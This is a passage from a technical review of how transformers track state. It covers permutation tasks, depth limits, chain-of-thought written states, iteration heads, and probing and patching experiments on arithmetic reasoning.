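| Method | Layers for 100 permutations | Probe for the state | Probe for parity |
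|---|---|---|---|
| One permutation at a time | About 100 | Accuracy rises by equal steps | Rises in step or stays flat |
| Tree | 7 | Accuracy roughly doubles with each layer | Rises with the state or stays flat |
| Parity, then tree | About 7 | Accuracy roughly doubles with each layer | Succeeds after a few layers |
| All at once | The same for any length | Succeeds after a few layers | Succeeds after a few layers |

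### Evidence for the tree and the parity shortcut

With both three and five objects, linear probes for the state became more accurate with depth at the rate expected of a tree. When Li and colleagues sorted the results for three objects by list length, from 5 to 100, each further layer made the state decodable for much longer lists. In models that used the parity shortcut, the probes gave the right state a probability of about one third from roughly layer 2, as expected if they could detect the parity but not distinguish between the three arrangements that share it. In tree models, linear probes could decode parity only at the last layer or not at all.

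The activation patching experiments used pairs of lists that differed only in the first permutation. The researchers ran the model on the altered list, replaced its activations at all positions up to some point with those from the original list, and checked whether this restored the original answer. In a tree-structured computation, information about the first permutation has reached the second position after one layer, the fourth after two and the eighth after three. Replacing activations at fewer positions than that at a given layer should therefore not restore the original answer, and the results followed this pattern.

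The models with the parity shortcut also had a region in the middle layers where patching restored only part of the original answer. Li and colleagues explained this by separating pairs whose final states had the same parity from pairs whose parities differed. When the parities matched, the pattern was the same as the tree's. When they differed, restoring part of the list after about layers 3 to 5 left the answer with the wrong parity, so the model had already collected the parity information by then. The probes detected parity slightly earlier. A probe can succeed as soon as some parity information is readable, while patching shows when the answer stops depending on the earlier positions for that information.

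The attention heads fit this account. For each head, Li and colleagues measured the percentage of tested list lengths at which it attends significantly more to odd permutations than to even ones. The two highest figures in a parity model for three objects were 90 and 86 percent. No head in a tree model exceeded 3.3 percent.

These results are stronger evidence against one-at-a-time updating than for the tree, because, as Li and colleagues point out, a model using a given method must show that method's pattern, but models using other methods might show it too. They could not explain how the parity models work out the rest of the answer, and suspect heuristics or memorization. Parity models tracked parity correctly on longer lists than they tracked the full state, and tree models generally did better on long lists than parity models.

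The same architecture can learn either method. GPT-2 models split about evenly between them, and changing only the order of the training data could change which one a model learned. Pythia models mostly learned the tree if they had already trained on ordinary text and the parity shortcut if they had not. Training a model to output parity before it started on permutations made it use the shortcut, even if it was a pretrained Pythia model that would otherwise have learned the tree. Adding a training signal from a linear classifier that read parity at an early layer had the same effect. In the chess networks, by contrast, joint training with a probe at the last layer had not improved the moves.

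### Why the number of layers limits tracking

A tree needs one more layer each time the list doubles, so a network with a fixed number of layers can use this method only up to a certain list length. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) asked when a transformer can avoid this limit. They studied every system with finitely many states and a fixed rule for moving between them, which includes the lamp and the permutations. They proved that a number of layers proportional to $\log T$ is always enough for a list of length $T$.

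Some permutation problems need only a fixed number of layers, however long the list. One layer is enough for parity, because attention can count the odd permutations and the feed-forward part can work out whether the count is odd. Tracking three objects also takes a fixed number of layers, because their arrangement follows from two counters, one for swaps that wraps around at two and one for rotations that wraps around at three. The group of permutations of three objects, $S_3$, is therefore *solvable*, meaning that it can be built up from commutative steps such as counters, while the group for five objects, $S_5$, is not.

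For five objects, Liu and colleagues proved that no transformer can output the correct state at every step on lists of every length, under these assumptions:

- The number of layers stays the same as the list grows.
- The width of the network grows no faster than some fixed power of $T$.
- The number of bits in each stored number grows no faster than $\log T$.
- Two classes of problems, $\mathsf{TC}^0$ and $\mathsf{NC}^1$, are different.

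The last assumption is the conjecture that two classes of problems, $\mathsf{TC}^0$ and $\mathsf{NC}^1$, are different. Most researchers believe it, but nobody has proved it. $\mathsf{TC}^0$ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, if the number of gates grows no faster than a power of the input's length and a gate may test whether at least $k$ of its inputs are on. In $\mathsf{NC}^1$, the number of layers may grow with the logarithm of the input's length, but each gate takes at most two inputs. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) explain in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that transformers of the kind just described can solve only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$, while multiplying permutations of five objects is as hard as any problem in $\mathsf{NC}^1$. If such a transformer could multiply lists of these permutations of every length, the two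 classes would be the same.

The theorem does not rule out tracking short lists. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) calculated that 32 layers are enough for problems of this family up to length 107, and 80 layers up to about 440,000. Their construction guarantees these lengths, but models can exceed what it guarantees for their depth, since Pythia-160M handled nearly 100 permutations with 12 layers. The theorem's limit applies only to a model that must answer without writing intermediate steps, since a scratchpad can remove it.

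In practice, transformers can need more layers for longer lists even where the theorem doesn't apply. Merrill and colleagues trained networks on three groups of 60 elements each and recorded the fewest layers needed for over 90 percent accuracy. On the even permutations of five objects, transformers needed more layers as the lists grew, as the theory predicts. They also needed more on a solvable group where order matters, even though fixed-depth circuits can solve it. Either transformers can't express those circuits or training fails to find them. A recurrent network, which passes a state vector from each position to the next, solved all three with one layer.

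These results also bear on the chess and box experiments, where the difficulty of tracking state depends on what information the text gives. Merrill and colleagues proved that tracking a chessboard from UCI moves is as hard as multiplying permutations of five objects, and they suggest that the piece letters in standard notation may make it easier. The standard box task doesn't have this difficulty, because a model can gather a box's contents after reading the question. Tang and colleagues found no step-by-step tracking on that task, but this doesn't show that their models were incapable of it.

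### What copying and simple text rules can explain

Copying explains much less here than it did for chess pieces or boxes, because after the first permutation no input token gives the current arrangement. The correct output may still appear in the input by coincidence. A list of 100 permutations of three objects will almost certainly contain all six possible tokens, but nothing marks the correct one. If the permutations are chosen uniformly at random, knowing all but one of them gives no information about their product. Always copying the first or latest token is therefore right one time in six for three objects and one time in 120 for five.

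Parity is the main thing a text-only baseline still has to cover, because a classifier can get it by counting odd permutations without keeping track of their order. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, worked out how well the best possible classifier of this kind can do. For lists of three or more permutations from $S_3$ or $S_5$, parity is all that it can always get right. Its accuracy on the full state approaches $1/f$ as the lists grow, where $f$ is the number of states that share a parity: one third for three objects and one sixtieth for five. If the permutations are random and equally likely, its advantage over $1/f$ on lists of length $t$ is at most

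$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{f}\right)\sqrt{\frac{t+3}{2^{t+1}}}$$

For 20 permutations of three objects, this is about 0.2 percentage points. A probe that is right a third of the time on such lists may therefore have detected only a count, even though its score is twice chance.

Zhang and Li found transformers that behave this way. Their main networks had four layers and were trained on lists of 100 permutations, with the correct state as the target at every position. Beyond the first several permutations, the networks for three objects usually got the parity right, and when they did, they predicted the correct state 33.3 percent of the time. For five objects, the figure was 1.7 percent. Shuffling the earlier permutations hardly changed the output at these lengths, though it would usually change the correct answer. More training did not necessarily help. After five million updates, a network for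 four objects was reliable only up to nine permutations.

The conditional measure described earlier can account for parity if the baseline receives it directly, because a linear classifier can't compute parity from the counts. The state of three objects carries $\log_2 6 \approx 2.58$ bits of information and parity supplies one of them, so activations that hold the full state should add 1.58 bits to this baseline. For five objects, they should add 5.91 bits.

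Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Sequential Group Composition* that no linear map from the input list gives the product. A linear baseline would therefore fail on lists that a more capable classifier could solve from the text alone. The same result makes it unlikely that Li and colleagues' linear probes did the multiplication themselves. Those probes also failed in early layers on lists where they succeeded in later layers, which suggests that the layers in between computed the product.

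### A question at every position

Even with copying ruled out, the model might not compute the state if nobody asked for it. In these experiments, the state at each position is also the next output, so a model that keeps a running record would look the same as one that computes the state only when asked. A probe at the last layer may be reading only the word that the model is about to produce. The results at earlier layers show how the model arrives at that word, but not that it would do the same computation while reading a story.

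A transformer may never learn the task if training includes fewer target states. Liu and colleagues found that transformers with up to 16 layers could learn all 19 systems they tested, including $S_5$, when every state served as a target, although they reported the best of 20 runs. When they randomly hid some of the targets for $S_5$, transformers could fail to find a good solution, while a recurrent network kept its accuracy.

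Training with a target at every position also doesn't guarantee that a transformer will learn the task. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) gave a transformer an initial arrangement of five objects and up to 16 permutations from a set of 12. Even with eight times the usual amount of training, the transformer did no better than chance on lists of more than eight permutations.

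*Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) turned the permutation task into records of Python sessions in which variables exchange values. Transformers learned it only when the records revealed the state often. But the model can read each revealed value later, so frequent reveals both add training targets and shorten the history it has to follow.

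## Permutation problems with the running state written at every step

The networks in the previous section had to output the arrangement after every permutation, but they never received their own outputs as input. If a model writes each arrangement into the text, the next arrangement depends on only two tokens, the last written arrangement and the next permutation.

### One lookup per step

With the states written out, the earlier example of three swaps becomes this text:

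213 132 213 | 213 312 321

The inputs come before the bar and the running states after it. To write the final 321, a network needs only the state before it, 312, and the third input, 213. If $q_i$ is the state after step $i$ and $m_i$ is the input at that step, then

$$q_i = q_{i-1} \cdot m_i$$

and the network can simply store the result for every possible pair. Three objects have six arrangements, which makes 36 pairs. A system with 60 states and 60 possible inputs has 3,600. The table stays the same size however long the list is, so the hundredth step is no harder than the second, except that the network has to find the hundredth input.

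The network can't replace this lookup by copying the last written state, because that state is also the correct next state only if the next permutation leaves every object in place. With 60 equally likely permutations, that happens one time in 60. A network that writes correct states must therefore compute something at every step. But it doesn't have to work through the list from the beginning, because the last written state gives the result of everything before it.

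### How written steps get around the limit on layers

In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers that writes $T$ intermediate tokens can compute anything that a circuit of $T$ gates (AND, OR and NOT) can. This holds even if each stored number has a fixed number of bits and the network's width grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

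In their construction, the network evaluates one gate per token. Attention fetches the values of the gate's two inputs from the text, the feed-forward part computes the gate's output, and the network writes that output as the next token. A value that took all the layers to compute then enters again at the first layer, so the next gate can use the network's full depth. A circuit that tracks five objects needs a number of gates proportional to the length of the list, so writing that number of steps is enough. The theorem in the previous section rules out solving lists of every length without these written steps.

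A transformer with fixed precision can't compute even a function as simple as parity at every input length if the number of steps it writes grows only logarithmically with that length. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) likewise found that a logarithmic number of steps adds little power, while a number proportional to the input's length adds more on sequential problems.

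Li and colleagues tested whether written states help only by giving the network more to learn from. They trained some networks with the running states as targets but not as input, as in the previous section, and others with the states written in the text. On permutations of five objects, only the networks with written states did well. The others usually scored about 20 percent, no better than guessing a number from one to five. Both groups had the same correct states to learn from, so the advantage came from being able to read the states back.

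Networks can still handle short lists without writing states. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested small networks on lists of random even permutations of five objects. Without writing states, two-layer networks computed the running state correctly for about the first 8 inputs, four-layer networks for about 30, and eight-layer networks for about 110. Four-layer networks that wrote every state solved lists of every length tested, up to 128.

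### The iteration head

A network that uses written states has to find the right input for each step. Some of the earliest detailed evidence of how networks do this came from very small ones. In *Iteration Head*, Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024) described a circuit that needs only two layers with one attention head each, then showed that trained networks contain it.

Their texts list $L$ inputs $x_1, \dots, x_L$, then a token that marks the end of the input, then the states $s_1, \dots, s_L$. Suppose there are three inputs, at positions 1 to 3. The end mark is at position 4, $s_1$ is at position 5 and $s_2$ is at position 6. The network is now at position 6 and has to write $s_3$:

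1. Attention in the first layer looks for the end mark and brings its position, 4, to the current token.
2. The first feed-forward part combines this with the current position, 6, to work out which input comes next: $6 - 4 + 1 = 3$.
3. Attention in the second layer looks for position 3 and brings the input there, $x_3$, to the current token.
4. The second feed-forward part combines $x_3$ with $s_2$ to get $s_3$. It already has $s_2$ because that is the current token, which the residual stream carries up from the embedding.

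The attention steps only retrieve information, so the rule for updating the state affects only the last step. Cabannes and colleagues call the attention steps an *iteration head*.

They trained networks on three tasks: copying a list of zeros and ones, computing its parity after each digit, and repeatedly applying a formula to numbers modulo 11. Parity is the same as the lamp problem, with each one standing for a press. Attention plots for the networks trained on copying or parity matched the circuit. At every state token, the first layer attended to the end mark and the second to the matching input, and this pattern hardly varied with the values in the list.

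Two interventions support this account. Cabannes and colleagues removed all attention except the connections in the circuit, and the network remained perfectly accurate. When they instead removed the first layer's attention to the end mark, or the second layer's attention to the matching input, accuracy fell to near chance. They also trained only the second feed-forward part of a network that had already learned copying, this time on parity. It reached 100 percent accuracy in fewer than 20 passes through the data, so the network could learn a new rule without changing its retrieval steps.

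The first intervention leaves only those connections, so the token that predicts $s_3$ receives no information about $x_1$, $x_2$ or $s_1$ except what the written $s_2$ contains. The network can't have a separate record of the history at that token, and it still makes no mistakes. This is stronger evidence about internal tracking than a failed probe, because the information has no other way to reach the token.

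Networks don't always learn this circuit. With small embeddings, the second layer sometimes attended only to every other input, and the first layer supplied the ones in between. On parity, even a one-layer network could learn to write the correct states, although the circuit needs two layers. Networks of this size can also easily compute parity by adding up the digits, so training can lead to several solutions. Training first on the modulo-11 formula, whose result depends on the order of the inputs, made the iteration head form sooner. After 200 passes on that task, networks learned parity in fewer than 30 more passes, compared with about 1,000 when trained on parity alone.

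### A multiplication table in the last layers

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, studied a larger network, with the same design as the 12-layer GPT-2. They used three systems with 60 states each, which Merrill and colleagues had also used:

- addition modulo 60, where the order of the inputs doesn't matter
- a combination of the even permutations of four objects and addition modulo 5, where order matters but the group is solvable
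- the even permutations of five objects, which are not solvable

The network read the inputs, then wrote all the running states. It learned all three systems almost perfectly on every list length used in training. Zhang and colleagues then tested whether it relied on patterns in the list of inputs. They divided the possible inputs into subsets, such as permutations that rotate three objects and permutations that rotate five, and trained the network on lists that each drew from a single subset. It remained perfectly accurate on lists that mixed the subsets. This result fits a network that looks up each step separately better than one that depends on what a typical list looks like.

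To find where the lookup happens, they used activation patching. They took two prompts with different correct next states, $q$ and $q'$, and replaced the output of one attention head or feed-forward part in the first prompt with its output in the second. If $P$ is the probability of a state before the replacement and $P^*$ the probability afterwards, the effect is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*(q') - P(q')}{P(q')} + \frac{P(q) - P^*(q)}{P^*(q)}\right]$$

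which is large if the replacement makes $q'$ more likely and $q$ less likely. Two sites stood out: the first feed-forward part at the token for the next input, and the last few feed-forward parts at the last written state. The first site mainly prepares the input for later use. At the second, the network combines the input with the written state, and the feed-forward part in the last layer supplied 72 percent of the increase in the correct state's score.

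Replacing single attention heads had little effect, probably because several heads bring the input to the last written state. Attention as a whole is still necessary, because when the researchers blocked it from that state to the input's token, the accuracy of a probe for the input fell from above 0.9 to nearly zero.

Each *neuron* in a feed-forward part responds to some pattern in the residual stream and adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to its response. Zhang and colleagues assigned neurons to states by examining all 3,600 pairs of a written state and an input, 60 of which lead to each next state. For each neuron, they took the 60 pairs for which it contributed most to the correct next state and compared them with the 60 pairs that lead to each state. They assigned the neuron to a state if at least 12 pairs matched, whereas 60 pairs chosen at random would produce one match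 on average. They could assign 90.0 percent of the neurons in the last layer this way, 79.6 percent in the second-to-last and 38.7 percent in the third-to-last. For about 15 percent of the last layer's neurons, all 60 pairs matched.

I think these percentages overstate how selective the neurons are. The ranking multiplies a neuron's activity by how much its output raises the score of the correct next state. A neuron that was equally active for all 3,600 pairs would therefore match one state's 60 pairs perfectly if its output strongly favored that state.

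Two other measures depend only on which neurons are active, so they avoid this problem. Let $N_p$ be the set of neurons active for prompt $p$. For two prompts with the same next state, *compression* is the number of neurons active in both, divided by the number active in at least one:

$$\text{Compression} = \frac{|N_p \cap N_{p'}|}{|N_p \cup N_{p'}|}$$

If each prompt activates 100 neurons and 90 are shared, compression is $90/110$, or about 0.82. For two prompts with different next states, *distinction* is one minus the same ratio. Both measures were close to 1 at every step, in all three systems and in a larger network. So prompts with different histories activated nearly the same neurons if they led to the same state, and almost entirely different neurons if they didn't.

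These comparisons were within a single step. At any one step, about 80 percent of the most active neurons in the last layer belonged to the correct next state, but these were only about a quarter of all the neurons assigned to that state. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the network uses partly different neurons for the same state at different steps.

Finding the right input depends on the length of the list, but the lookup doesn't. A version of the network trained on lists of up to 20 inputs was right on 98.3 percent of lists with 21 inputs, 52.7 percent of lists with 23 and none of the lists with 30. The errors may come from retrieving the input, which in the iteration head requires subtracting positions, though Zhang and colleagues did not establish this.

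### Why a computed transition is not a record of the history

The correct next state is not in the text, so neurons that encode it can't have copied it. This makes the result better evidence of computation than most results from probes for chess pieces or boxes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the network has recovered a *finite state automaton*, a system with a fixed set of states and a rule for moving between them.

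The neurons show that the network has learned the rule, but not that it tracks the current state independently of the text. Suppose two completely different lists of inputs both lead to the written state 312, and the next input is the same. A network that ignores everything before 312 will activate the same neurons for both lists. Compression and distinction would both be 1, even though the network has kept no information about the earlier inputs.

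A network that kept its own record of the history would give the same results, because its record would agree with the written states, which are all correct. The lamp stories that state the right condition after every press had the same problem. Making the written state false is one way to tell the two networks apart.

### When the latest written state is false

Zhang and colleagues tested their network on texts with false states. The network's next prediction was still almost perfect when an older state was false, but accuracy fell to 0.017 when the latest one was. The network must therefore have depended on the latest written state, and any internal record of the true state had almost no influence on its output.

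Lack of capacity can't fully explain this. Pythia-160M, which also has 12 layers, learned to track lists of nearly 100 permutations without written states. Zhang and colleagues' network could in principle have learned to compute the state from the inputs and use that result when the written state was wrong, but predicting its training texts didn't require this.

It is natural to assume that the network takes the false state as its starting point and applies the next input correctly. The reported accuracy can't confirm this. In these systems, applying the same input to two different states always gives two different results. If the latest written state is false, a correct transition from it can therefore never produce the true next state:

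| What the network does after a false latest state | Expected accuracy on the true next state |
|---|---|
| Uses its own record of the history | Close to 1 |
| Applies the next input correctly to the false state | 0 |
| Guesses among the 60 states | 0.0167 |

The result of 0.017 fits guessing better than correct transitions, unless the researchers drew the "false" states at random from all 60. In that case, one in 60 would have been true by accident, and a network that always applied the rule correctly would also have scored 0.0167. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the errors equaled the correct transition from the false state, which would show which explanation is right. The neuron results make correct transitions likely, since the network had learned the result for every pair of state and input.

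Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, reports this figure for pretrained language models on a similar task. The models tracked four letters in four numbered boxes through 2 to 24 swaps. After seeing three worked examples, they wrote out each swap and the full resulting arrangement. Xin then gave them the beginning of such a solution, with its last arrangement replaced by a different one, and let them continue.

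The most capable models nearly always continued correctly from the false arrangement. Qwen3-14B did so in 97.3 percent of cases as a pretrained model and in 99.6 percent after post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Gemma 3 12B did so in 98.4 percent. No model returned to the true arrangement in more than 6 percent of cases. The smallest models followed the false arrangement much less often, but they rarely returned to the true one either. Qwen3-0.6B returned to the true one in only 3 to 4 percent of cases and usually produced an arrangement that fit neither. Tracking mistakes don't fully explain the difference between small and large models, because the small ones followed the false arrangement less often even on problems where their own steps had been correct up to that point.

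For most of these problems, the models may have had no better information than the written state. When Xin asked for the answer without written steps, every capable model was at chance on problems with four or more swaps. The problems with two swaps are more informative, because the post-trained Qwen3-14B solved 58 percent of them without writing anything. Even if every case where it didn't follow the false arrangement was among these 300 two-swap problems, it still followed the false arrangement in at least 97 percent of them. The model could often work out the true answer, but it almost never gave that answer when the text contained a false state.

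As Xin points out, the model may still have computed the true state but not used it. The worked examples also encourage the model to continue from the latest line.

### After training on false states

Zhang and colleagues then trained their network on texts in which the latest state could be false. Accuracy on such texts rose from 0.017 to 0.896. To answer correctly, the network had to get the true state from somewhere other than the latest written token.

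Probes at the false token could read the false state until the last feed-forward layer, where they could read the correct next state instead. Zhang and colleagues propose that the network recovers the true previous state from the activations at the token before the false one. Suppose the text should contain the states $q_1, q_2, q_3$, but has a false value in place of $q_3$. The network computes the true $q_3$ at the token $q_2$, before the false value appears, so it can still take $q_3$ from the activations at $q_2$ and combine it with the fourth input to get $q_4$.

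To test this, the researchers blocked the last layer's attention to the token before the false one. The probe's accuracy for the correct next state fell from above 0.9 to nearly zero. In the network trained only on correct states, the same change made little difference. The probes don't clearly show the true previous state at the false token, so this experiment is the main evidence that the network retrieves it.

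The structure of a transformer suggests that training on false states changed the layer at which the network computes the state, as well as the positions it attends to. Attention in the last layer can read only an earlier token's representation from before its last feed-forward block, and in the original network that block did most of the computation of the next state. The network trained on false states must therefore have the true state, or most of what it needs to compute it, at least one layer earlier.

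This is internal tracking by the definition used here, since the network uses a value that it computed and that the text contradicts. But the tracking doesn't need to cover the whole history. At the token $q_2$, the network can compute $q_3$ from the written $q_2$ and the third input, so it only has to go back one step. This method would fail if the last two written states were both false, while a network that followed all the inputs would still be right. Zhang and colleagues don't report a test with two false states in a row.

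### States that the text skips

Leaving states out of the training text also changes what the network computes. Zhang and colleagues randomly omitted written states, but never the last one. They then gave the trained network a text that ended with $q_{i-1}$ and used linear probes to look for later states at that token. They could read $q_i$, $q_{i+1}$ and $q_{i+2}$, although none of these had been written yet. Later states became readable at deeper layers.

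The order suggests that the network computes each of these states from the one before. But it could instead have learned to compute $q_{i+1}$ directly by combining two inputs. To test this, the researchers suppressed $q_i$ in the activations and probed for $q_{i+1}$. The probe's accuracy dropped almost to zero, so the network seems to compute $q_i$ first, even though it may never write it. Tang and colleagues looked for this step-by-step computation across layers in the box task and did not find it.

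The network may compute the later states just to predict the next token, without planning ahead. If the training text omits each state with probability one half, the next token after $q_{i-1}$ is $q_i$ half of the time, $q_{i+1}$ a quarter of the time and $q_{i+2}$ an eighth of the time, except near the end of the list. The network has to give each of these a suitable probability, so it has reason to compute all three. A probe may also be reading these candidates for the next token, as in Han and colleagues' experiments. That doesn't make them copies, but it limits what they can show about a network whose next token is always $q_i$.

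He and colleagues found that skipping could also prevent learning. Their networks wrote only every $k$-th state, so each written state required combining the previous written state with $k$ inputs. All of these networks stayed at chance, and only those that wrote every state succeeded. For small gaps, the failure probably wasn't due to a lack of layers, because four-layer networks could track about 30 inputs when they had every running state as a target. It is more likely that regular gaps never give the network an example of a single step, whereas random gaps do, so the network can learn the table for one step first and then apply it repeatedly.

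### Erasing the written states

Another way to measure reliance is to remove the written states. He and colleagues let their trained networks write out all the states, then replaced these with filler, random tokens or a fixed template before the networks gave their final answer. On even permutations of five objects, accuracy fell from 1.000 to between 0.0148 and 0.0188, about the 0.0167 expected from guessing. Accuracy also fell to chance for networks that the researchers had trained further by rewarding only correct final answers.

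For long enough lists, accuracy has to fall to chance once the content of the written steps is gone. He and colleagues prove that no transformer can then do better than the best circuit with a fixed number of layers, and such circuits can only guess on this problem. But accuracy also fell to chance on lists of 8 inputs, which a four-layer network trained without written states can easily handle.

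The result is more striking for addition modulo 60, where order doesn't matter and a network can find the answer in one pass. Networks trained without written states remained fully accurate on lists of 128 numbers, but those trained with written states fell to chance after the erasure on this task too. They could have learned to add the numbers directly, but training with the running total in the text apparently left them unable to do so when the total was missing.

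As with the chess network that lost its piece names, the altered text is unlike anything in training. The network had always answered right after a written state and had never needed to retrieve the state from anywhere else. It might still have computed running states at the input tokens without having learned to use them after filler. Probing the input tokens would test this. The best comparison would be with a network of the same size trained with the same running states as targets but never given them as input. Zhang and colleagues placed their state probes at the last written token, where the probes can't distinguish a network that relies on the text from one that keeps its own record.

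In these small networks, how a written state affects the network's computation therefore depends on how reliable and complete the states were during training. When the states were always present and correct, the network learned to start from the latest one and showed no sign of checking it against the inputs. When some were false, it learned to use a value from one step earlier, and when some were missing, it learned to compute several steps in a row. Keeping a longer record of its own would probably help a network only if the written states in its training texts were often wrong for many steps at a time.

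## Step-by-step arithmetic and when a value first appears in the activations

In the permutation experiments, small networks learned a single task from texts that nearly always contained the running states. General-purpose language models write such intermediate values on their own when they work through an arithmetic problem. If a probe finds a value in the activations before the model writes it, the value can't have been copied from the text, unless the same number appears elsewhere in it.

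### One problem, token by token

Suppose the question is "A = 3, B = A + 4, C = B × 2. What is C?" and the model answers "B = 3 + 4 = 7. C = 7 × 2 = 14." If every number and symbol is one token, these are the positions that matter:

| Value | Where the model could first have it | Where it needs it at the latest |
|---|---|---|
| A = 3 | At the "3" in the question, which states it | At the "=" before "3 + 4" |
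| B = 7 | At the "4" in the question | At the "=" before "7" |
| C = 14 | At the "2" in the question | At the "=" before "14" |

A model can produce the same text whether it computes each value early or just before writing it. If it computes them early, its activations already contain 7 at the "4" and 14 at the "2", and the written steps only repeat those results.

For C, it also matters whether the model has written 7 yet. Until it has, the network must do both steps internally to get 14. After that, it only has to double the written 7, much as the permutation networks looked up each new state from the last written one. The best place to test for internal tracking is therefore the last token before the reasoning starts, which here is the question mark.

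Finding the final answer in a model's activations doesn't show that the model has computed every intermediate value. If the question were "Is C greater than 10?", a model that represents only the rough size of the numbers could reach "yes" at the question mark without computing 7 or 14. A model could also have computed 7 but not yet doubled it.

### Values before the reasoning begins

*Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024) ran this test on nine models, with a separate linear probe for each token, layer and variable. On problems of the form "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3", the probes identified the value of B in 50.5 percent of cases and A in 17.9 percent before Qwen2.5-7B began its written reasoning. Both figures rose to about 100 percent during the reasoning.

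So the model often had the value that takes one step to compute, but seldom the one that takes two. The order of the equations probably contributes, because the model can't compute B until it reaches the final "3", and A depends on B, so it has to compute both from that token onward. In the problem with 3, 7 and 14, it could compute B earlier and have it ready when C's equation comes. The figures near 100 percent are weaker evidence, because once the model has written a value, a probe can copy it.

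Kudo and colleagues made sure that the training and test problems had no arithmetic expressions in common. A probe therefore couldn't score well by memorizing that "2 + 3" goes with 5. It could still do the addition itself, though. Suppose the activations represent 2 and 3 as amounts along two directions. A linear probe can add these amounts to get $x = 5$ and give each candidate answer $k$ the score

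$$kx - \tfrac{1}{2}k^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}x^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(x-k)^2$$

which is highest when $k = x$. Some of the 50.5 percent could come from this. But A is also just a sum, $1 + 2 + 3$, and the probes rarely found it, so they can't have been very good at adding up numbers from the question. A useful control would be to train the same probe to predict a sum that the problem doesn't call for, such as $1 + 2$. If it did as well on that sum as on B, its success with B would say little about the model.

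Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from this study. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models reason in several steps, cites the 2024 version as evidence that written reasoning often justifies an answer the model already had. The published version, however, is titled *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (chain of thought). For values that take two steps to compute, the low figure for A supports the later title. The evidence for B is mixed, because the probes could read it about half of the time before the model wrote anything.

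### Arithmetic with no written steps

Models can also answer some problems immediately, without writing any steps, but this ability depends heavily on model size. *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?* (2024) reports that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct correctly answered more than half of its five-step addition and subtraction problems without written steps, while models with about 7 billion parameters could hardly do so without special training.

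Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, studied where this computation happens. Their main example was Llama-3-8B on sums of three numbers, such as "3 + 4 + 5 =", which it got right 99.4 percent of the time. The model could compute 7 at the "4" and add 5 later. To find out whether it needs to, they restricted its 32 layers in three stages:

1. After the first 15 layers, they replaced the activations at every token with an average over many other problems that had the same token in the same place.
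2. In the next two layers, only the last token could attend to the other tokens.
3. In the remaining 15 layers, the last token had to finish the calculation alone.

At every stage, they let tokens attend to a marker at the start of the text, because the model breaks down without it. If $h_t(p)$ is the activation vector at position $t$ for problem $p$ after 15 layers, the replacement in the first stage is

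$$\tilde{h}_t = \mathbb{E}_{p'}\left[h_t(p') \mid p'_t = p_t\right]$$

where $p'$ ranges over problems with the same operations and $p'_t$ is its token at position $t$. The new vector at "4" still shows that the second number is 4, but it is an average over all possible first numbers, so it can't contain the sum 7. In the later layers, the "4" can't attend to the "3" either. The restricted model nevertheless solved 99.5 percent of the problems that the full model had solved.

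Llama-3-8B therefore doesn't need a partial sum at the second number, but it might still compute a redundant one there. Mamidanna and colleagues did not train probes for the partial sum, so they did not rule this out, although their result is sometimes taken to do so. There is some further evidence against a redundant copy. They could remove 59 of the 64 attention heads in the two layers where the last token reads the others and keep 95.5 percent accuracy. Three of the most important remaining heads each attended to a different one of the three numbers, and the heads behaved similarly in the unrestricted model. If the last token relied on a 7 stored at the "4", it would not have to read the 3.

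At the last token, the model may compute 7 on the way to 12, or it may add all three numbers at once. Mamidanna and colleagues converted the last token's activations at each layer directly into scores for the next word, a method called the *logit lens*. The final answer became clear around layer 24, but this doesn't show whether the model computed 7 first.

The finding also depends on the format. The restricted model did perfectly on two-number sums in the form "The sum of 3 and 4 is", but almost always failed on short Python programs and on stories about cookies. The full model got at least 99 percent of these right. The Python programs assign the numbers to *a* and *b* and then print their sum, which is closer to the problem with A, B and C than a bare sum is. This format probably requires more computation at earlier tokens, although that computation may only connect each variable's name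 to its number.

Mamidanna and colleagues suggest that the model delays the computation because it was trained on next-token prediction. After "3 + 4" the next token is often another "+", and predicting it doesn't require 7. Computing 7 at that point would be pre-caching, and Wu and colleagues found little pre-caching in small models trained on ordinary text.

A model may also reach correct answers without following the steps in order. Pan and colleagues report that Lin and colleagues (2025) found that models answering without written steps often ignored the order of operations, even where it mattered. This approach worked on problems with a fixed format but failed when the researchers shuffled the premises. A probe for the final answer could succeed on such a model even if the model never computed the intermediate values.

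### Knowing what to compute next

A model may also work out how the quantities in a problem are related before it computes any of their values. Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 2.1*, probed for these relationships in grade-school math problems. One kind of probe predicted whether one quantity depends on another, for example when C depends on A through B, and another predicted whether a quantity is needed next.

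The probes for dependence were right at least 97.9 percent of the time, both for pairs that depend on each other and for pairs that don't. The probes for what comes next were right for 86.7 to 99.7 percent of the needed quantities, depending on the test set and the format, and for at least 97.7 percent of the others. Ye and colleagues report the two groups separately, so a probe that always output "no" can't explain the scores.

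It is less clear how much of the probes' success comes from their own training. Each probe consists of a linear classifier and a small trainable change to the embeddings, while the rest of the network stays fixed. *Physics of Language Models: Part 2.2* (2024) argues that because this change is so small, the success comes mostly from the network. The paper reports training a probe of the same design for 100,000 steps, with up to 256 examples per step, and acknowledges that this is a lot of data. It therefore also tests a second version with more trainable parameters and far fewer examples.

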